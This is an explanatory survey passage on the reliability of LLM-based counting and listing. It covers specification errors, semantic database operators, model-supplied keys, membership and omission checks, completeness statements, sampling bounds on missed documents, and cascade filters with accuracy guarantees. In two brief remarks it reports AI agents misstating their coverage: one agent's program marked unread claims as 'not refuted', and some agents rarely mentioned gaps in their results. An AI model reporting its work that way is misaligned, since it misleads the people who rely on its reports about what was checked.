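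When a program does the arithmetic, the most common remaining error is asking it for the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues examined 148 wrong answers for which the program had returned a result. In 42 cases the reference answer or the automatic judge was at fault, and two were unclear. None of the other 104 errors came from the program's execution. In 51, the specification of what to compute was wrong. Another 21 came from wrong rows in the ledger, 21 from the model misusing a correct result, and 11 from something outside what the program had computed.

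The specification errors are familiar from ordinary database work. A search for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". When asked about three editing commands, the model often included a fourth that only displays a file. Generating five specifications for the same question didn't help, because the model tended to make the same choice each time. When the researchers wrote the correct specifications, the system answered 99.2% of the test questions about events that the ledger records.

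If no row matches, TallyMem reports nothing instead of zero, because the query may have used a search term that never occurs in the log. This rule avoids false zeros, but it also prevents the system from confirming that a count really is zero.

Some questions have no single correct specification. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with invented counts:

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
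|---|---|---|
| How many stores opened near headquarters recently? | Within 5 km in the last 6 months: 8 | Within 20 km in the last 3 years: 47 |
| How many experiments mention dataset X? | Counting papers: 52 | Counting sections of papers: 136 |
| How many employees did not complete at least three safety courses? | Completed fewer than three: 189 | Left three different courses unfinished: 37 |

A person who receives "47" can't tell which interpretation of the question produced it. The DFA system asks the user a clarifying question before it counts. In tests where another model played the user, this step led to a correctly reworded question 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Having the model name the type of ambiguity first raised these figures by 6 to 22 percentage points.

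### Model calls inside a database query

A database can also call a model while it runs a query. To answer "How many contracts that expire this quarter let the supplier raise prices without notice?", the database can compare the dates and a model can read the price clauses. The part of the query that calls the model is called a semantic operator.

Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, define a semantic filter on a table R with a condition l, written in ordinary language, as

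Filter(R, l) = {r ∈ R | r ⊨ l}

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so the result is the set of rows for which the condition is true. An SQL filter has the same form, but the database evaluates its condition exactly. A semantic filter uses a model to judge each row, so its result is only an estimate of the set in the definition.

The researchers' benchmark, LROBench, contains 290 questions that need one semantic operator and 60 that need several. On row filters, the models had an average F1 of about 0.94 when they judged one row at a time:

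| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row per call | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| All rows in one prompt | 0.945 | 0.917 | 0.846 |

Putting all the rows in one prompt is much cheaper, at about a fifth of the cost for GPT-5. But the benchmark's tables average only 139 rows, because experts had to check every answer by hand. Su and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-5 a table of more than 10,000 soccer players and asked which were born after the fall of the Berlin Wall, a question a program could answer from the birth dates. With everything in one prompt, accuracy fell quickly as the number of rows grew, and somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 rows the output became malformed, although the prompt was far below GPT-5's limit. One call per row gave a perfect F1 until the test ran out of time. Batches of up to about 100 rows kept quality high and cost less.

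An F1 of 0.94 still leaves errors in any count taken from the filtered rows, and an average over many questions doesn't show how many rows the filter missed in a particular table.

A semantic join matches rows from two tables when their values differ in form but mean the same thing, such as "IBM" and "International Business Machines". Checking every pair in two tables of 1,000 rows each takes a million model calls. *SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of calls by 93% on average by sending groups of rows from both tables together. Pairwise checking can also be less accurate. In Su and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.80 when it judged one pair at a time and 0.84 when it saw all the candidates, since it could then pick the closest match.

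A semantic aggregate gives a model a group of rows and gets back one result, such as diners' favorite dish according to their reviews. *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (Yasser, Dorbani and Mhedhbi, 2026) describes a query that joins papers through their citations, then asks a model which technical terms each set of three linked papers has in common. Because the model reads several rows at once in a semantic aggregate, it can make the same errors as when it counts by reading. For a question that asks for a number, a semantic filter followed by an ordinary COUNT is safer.

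Writing these queries by hand takes expertise. Lin and colleagues' SEMA-SQL system translates an ordinary question into a query with semantic operators, and 93.3% of its queries were valid, ran without errors and had the right meaning. It also decides when to call the model. In the contract question, the database should compare the dates first, so that the model reads three price clauses instead of five. Such changes reduced running time by 28% and token use by 21%.

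Errors accumulate when a query uses several semantic operators. Su and colleagues combined the best version of each operator, and the resulting set correctly answered up to 52 of the 60 harder questions (86.7%). Most of these questions need two operators, and two steps that each succeed 93% of the time would both succeed about 86% of the time.

### A query plan over the model's memory

In the examples so far, the database supplies the rows, though in one of Lin and colleagues' examples the model supplies a column from memory. The question is how many test takers there are at schools in counties with more than two million people. The database lists the schools and their counties but not the populations. The query takes each county from the table, gets its population from the model, keeps those above two million, joins them to the test results and adds up the test takers. Every question to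 the model is a forward query, since an article on a county normally names it before giving its population.

GALOIS, which Yasser and colleagues list among the databases that call language models, goes further and runs an SQL query when there is no table at all. The model supplies the rows as well as the missing column. To count the people born in Lyon, such a system would work in three steps:

1. It prompts the model to list people. These names are the keys, meaning the values that identify each row.
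2. For each name, it asks the model for the person's birthplace.
3. A program keeps the names whose birthplace is Lyon and counts them.

A model without inverse facts can still answer an inverse question by looking up the forward fact for each candidate. This method does the same, except that the model also writes the list of candidates.

That list is the weak point because no later step can restore a name the model leaves off it, as with the entities that the GPTKB program never reached. The system can keep asking for more names until the model gives no new ones, but the list may still be incomplete.

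The list is likely to be more complete for some sets than for others. A list of countries is short, well known and printed in many places, unlike a list of everyone the model has read about. REAP's scores fit this pattern, as they are much higher on land borders than on award winners.

Su and colleagues also found that models do worse at supplying rows than at supplying columns. They had a second model judge whether the generated entries matched the correct ones. The table shows the better of two methods in each case.

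| Task | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a column to existing rows | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Add new rows | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

These scores measure whether the entries were right, not how many rows the models left out, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a key list is complete.

Most of the lookups in a full scan are wasted, so a system could save calls by first asking for people born in Lyon. But this is an inverse, set-valued query, so it brings back both difficulties the plan was meant to avoid. Asking for French people first is a compromise, though, like any filter, it may drop a correct name.

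The safer plan is to take the keys from outside the model, as SEMA-SQL did with the counties. A payroll file can list all the employees of Halden Optics, and a league's records can list all its players. The model then only has to answer forward queries, and the program can check that it asked about every name. This is useful when a reliable list exists but lacks the needed column, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a table of basketball players that omits the year each entered the professional draft. It would help less with the natives of Lyon, because anyone with a complete list of people would probably have their birthplaces too.

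## Checking members, omissions and totals

Someone who asks about Halden Optics and reads "Ada, Bruno and Farid work there, so the company has three employees" has three separate claims to check:

- Everyone on the list belongs there.
- Nobody is missing.
- The total is right.

In the fictional table, everyone on this list works at Halden Optics, but Dario is missing and the total should be four. Even a correct total wouldn't prove the list correct, because a list with one missing name and one wrong name has the same total as the correct list.

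A total from another source can expose an omission. If every name on a list is correct, no name appears twice, and the length matches a reliable total, nobody is missing. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* suggests finding such totals in text and comparing them with the number of matching entries in a database. For example, a sentence giving the number of physics Nobel winners as 218 could be checked against the number of winners in the database. The total has to be current, though. The data Bui and colleagues used in 2026 has 229 winners.

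### Checking the members

A reader can check membership one name at a time, either by asking a forward question ("Where does Ada work?") or by opening a source that states the fact. The work grows with the length of the list, regardless of how many people might have been on it. A model can often pass this check on facts it couldn't produce unaided, much as released models did better when they could choose from four options.

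Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this gap between generating and verifying facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They tested whether each model could name the cure, accept the right cure when offered it, and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to generate the answers, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

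Large commercial models showed a similar gap on real facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If these rates applied to a list of 100 entries, half of them wrong, the check would keep 40 correct entries and 6 wrong ones, raising precision from 50% to 87%. It would also remove 10 correct entries, so checking members can create omissions.

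The 88% may be too high for a model's own mistakes. The researchers chose the wrong scores in this test, whereas a wrong answer that a model produces is one it already rated as likely. Whatever led to the error can also lead the model to approve it. The study contains several results that point the same way:

- After the researchers trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both. A model with this weakness might confirm Bruno as an employee of both his old company and his new one.
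- GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about S&P 500 closing prices correctly, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. A second company's model is therefore not a fully independent check.
- With more reasoning, OpenAI's models accepted more correct statements and also more incorrect ones.

A model's check is better evidence when it uses something the first answer didn't, such as a document in the prompt. The document may be out of date, but a person can check its date. Without a document, an open question such as "Where does Bruno work?" at least doesn't give the model an answer to agree with, although Davidson and colleagues found that models are worse at producing answers than at judging them.

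### Why correct members don't rule out omissions

Checking the members gives no information about what is missing, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Suppose a search returns 500 documents and leaves out 20,000. Whether none or all of the 20,000 qualify, every check on the 500 gives the same result, so a method that looks only at the 500 can't rule out that the search missed 20,000 qualifying documents. The same limit applies to retrieve-verify-retrieve, where the model judges only passages that a search has already returned.

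Checking for omissions requires a bounded set of candidates, such as the employees in a payroll file or the contracts in a folder, and a record of which ones somebody examined. The record has to distinguish candidates that a reader rejected from those that nobody read. In one agent's run, a program failed to make this distinction and marked unread claims as "not refuted".

The condition also has to be definite. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate counts, so a list of his hobbies can't be complete in the way that a list of United Nations members can.

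Where no boundary exists, the overlap between two lists can be used to estimate the size of the full set. If two independent lists have 80 correct names each and share 64, the usual estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Two replies from the same model are a poor basis for this calculation because they can miss the same names. Suppose a set has 100 members, the model never names 10 of them, and each reply contains a random 80 of the other 90. The replies will share about 71 names, so the estimate will be about 90. Together they will contain about 89 names, so the combined list will look 99% complete when it is 89% complete.

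### Open and closed worlds

A fact missing from a database can be interpreted in two ways. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The survey illustrates this with a database that records Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The database also lacks her French citizenship, so the closed-world assumption would wrongly imply that she was not a French citizen.

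The closed-world assumption suits a payroll or a professional sports league, where people become members by signing up. Public databases such as Wikidata mostly use the open-world assumption, which makes some questions impossible to answer strictly. For example, nobody can safely list the Nobel laureates who aren't US citizens, because US citizenship might be missing from any laureate's entry.

Query software doesn't apply this caution. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (2014) points out that people usually treat data in RDF, a standard format for publishing facts, as incomplete, but SPARQL queries treat it as complete. A query's answer is exact for the entries in the database but is no evidence about missing ones. A count of distinct, correct entries is therefore only a minimum, and a single missing entry can make a maximum wrong. In the survey's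 example, a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets may return the wrong person if Geoffrey Marcy is missing.

A completeness statement declares that one part of a database, such as its list of Oscar winners, is complete. The closed-world assumption then applies to that part, so a person who isn't listed didn't win. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) explains how a query engine could use machine-readable completeness statements to show users whether an answer is complete.

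Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, built COOL-WD, a tool for adding completeness statements to Wikidata and reasoning from them. Suppose one statement declares the staff list of Halden Optics complete, and four others declare the birthplace records of Ada, Bruno, Dario and Farid complete. If the data list only those four as employees, a program can infer that its answer to "Where were the employees of Halden Optics born?" is complete. This kind of inference is very hard to compute in general, so Darari and colleagues found a restricted class of statements that a program can handle at Wikidata's scale.

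Wikidata also lets editors record that no value exists. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Alan Turing, whose entry records that he had no spouse. This distinguishes a true zero from missing data, which a blank field can't do. But such a statement depends on the editor who made it, and like a completeness statement, it can go out of date.

### Sampling what was left out

If nobody has declared a collection complete and reading all of it is impractical, a random sample of the rejected documents can put an upper limit on how many the search missed. Suppose a search returns 500 documents, all correct, and leaves out 20,000. A person then reads 300 random documents from those left out, makes no errors, and finds none that qualifies.

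If a share p of the remainder qualified, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this is 0.049. A larger share would make the result less likely still, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This is about 1% of the remainder, or 200 documents. (The exact calculation for sampling without replacement gives 197.) Completeness is therefore at least

500 / (500 + 200) ≈ 71%

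The sample also gives a range of 500 to about 700 for the total. It would have quantified the gaps that the OpenAI agents in *MExAS* rarely mentioned.

These are worst cases, and the search may have missed nothing. A tighter guarantee requires more reading:

| Documents read, none qualifying | Missed, at most | Completeness, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 149 | 400 | 56% |
| 299 | 200 | 71% |
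| 598 | 100 | 83% |
| about 2,100 | 26 | 95% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better, even if it uses each result to choose the next document. The number of documents a method must read is proportional to the number left out divided by the number of omissions to rule out.

The calculation assumes that the list was final before sampling began. If the sample turns up a missed document and the developer improves the search in response, the new list needs a new sample. Finding one qualifying document among the 300 would have raised the upper limit on missed documents to about 314 and lowered the minimum completeness to 61%.

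The reader's errors matter more. If the reader recognizes only 80% of qualifying documents, the limit rises to about 250 and completeness may be as low as 67%. If the reader is the model that made the list, it may reject the same documents for the same reasons, so finding no hits in a sample would be little evidence that the list is complete.

### The same check in legal review

Lawyers use this method when they must hand over every relevant document in a large collection. Software selects the documents, and the lawyers sample the unreviewed remainder to estimate elusion, the share of those remaining documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents gives an estimate with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field.

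That margin applies to the share of the remainder, not to completeness. In the example above, a 2% margin on 20,000 documents is 400 documents, almost as many as the search found. But if none of the 2,399 sampled documents were relevant, the search could have missed at most about 25, and completeness would be at least 95%. How precisely a sample can estimate completeness therefore depends on its result as well as its size. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of greatly exaggerating how accurately sampling can estimate completeness. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned against treating a small sample with no relevant documents as a sign of perfect completeness.

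### Filters that promise a set accuracy

Some database systems offer a guarantee with the answer. Having a strong model judge every row in a semantic filter is expensive, so these systems leave the easy rows to a cheaper model. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, LOTUS, does this. The cheaper model scores each row, and LOTUS sets two cutoffs using a sample of rows that the strong model has judged. It accepts rows above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong model.

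*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) labels documents in three stages. A small model first judges a short extract from each document, then reads the whole document if its confidence was low. If its confidence is still low, the document goes to GPT-5.5. The default settings guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the final labels match those GPT-5.5 would have given.

This guarantees agreement with GPT-5.5, not correctness. If GPT-5.5 is wrong about 6% of the documents, a 90% guarantee ensures only 84% accuracy. Hou and colleagues' guarantee for their own filter has the same limit, and *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes treating the strong model's answers as the truth as standard in this field. The difference between agreement and correctness can be large. In *PROBE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested queries with few matches, and a strong model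 that judged every row had an average F1 of only 0.797.

A guarantee of overall accuracy is also nearly useless for finding rare items. Zhao and colleagues tested a query that matches images to the airlines whose logos they show, and only 5 of its 230,400 pairs match. A filter that rejected every pair would be more than 99.99% accurate but have a completeness of zero. A random sample of 10% of the pairs would contain none of the five matches 59% of the time, so a system trained on that sample may have no correct examples to learn from.

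CascadeFilter's results include a less extreme case, a query for airline conversations that ended in a cancellation. The system was 90.7% accurate on this query. Hou and colleagues report that only about 1.5% of the conversations in this dataset are cancellations, so rejecting every conversation would have been about 98.5% accurate. The published scores imply an F1 of about 0.24 on the cancellations alone. This is consistent with a filter that found nearly all the cancellations but also returned about six other conversations for each one. Counting the conversations returned by such a filter would give roughly seven times the true number.

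The promised agreement wasn't always reached either. He and colleagues ran each of 13 tests 20 times, and agreement fell below 90% in 9 of the 260 runs, which is within the promised 5% failure rate overall. But six of those nine were among the 20 runs of the cancellation query, a failure rate of 30%. They note that they still have to check these counts against the logs and do not claim to have validated the guarantee in practice. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) compared four systems on ten tasks and found that BARGAIN met its accuracy targets most reliably but used the strong model more than LOTUS did, while LOTUS was less reliable on some of the hard tasks.

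BARGAIN can also guarantee precision or completeness instead of accuracy, which suits list questions better. The guarantee is still relative to the strong model's labels, and Zhao and colleagues point out that both measures are hard to estimate from few matches. A person could avoid relying on those labels by reading a random sample of the rejected rows, but the sample must be large when matches are rare. If a filter returned five correct pairs from the airline query, someone would have to read about 104,000 of the rejected pairs and find no match to show with 95% confidence that it had missed fewer than five others.
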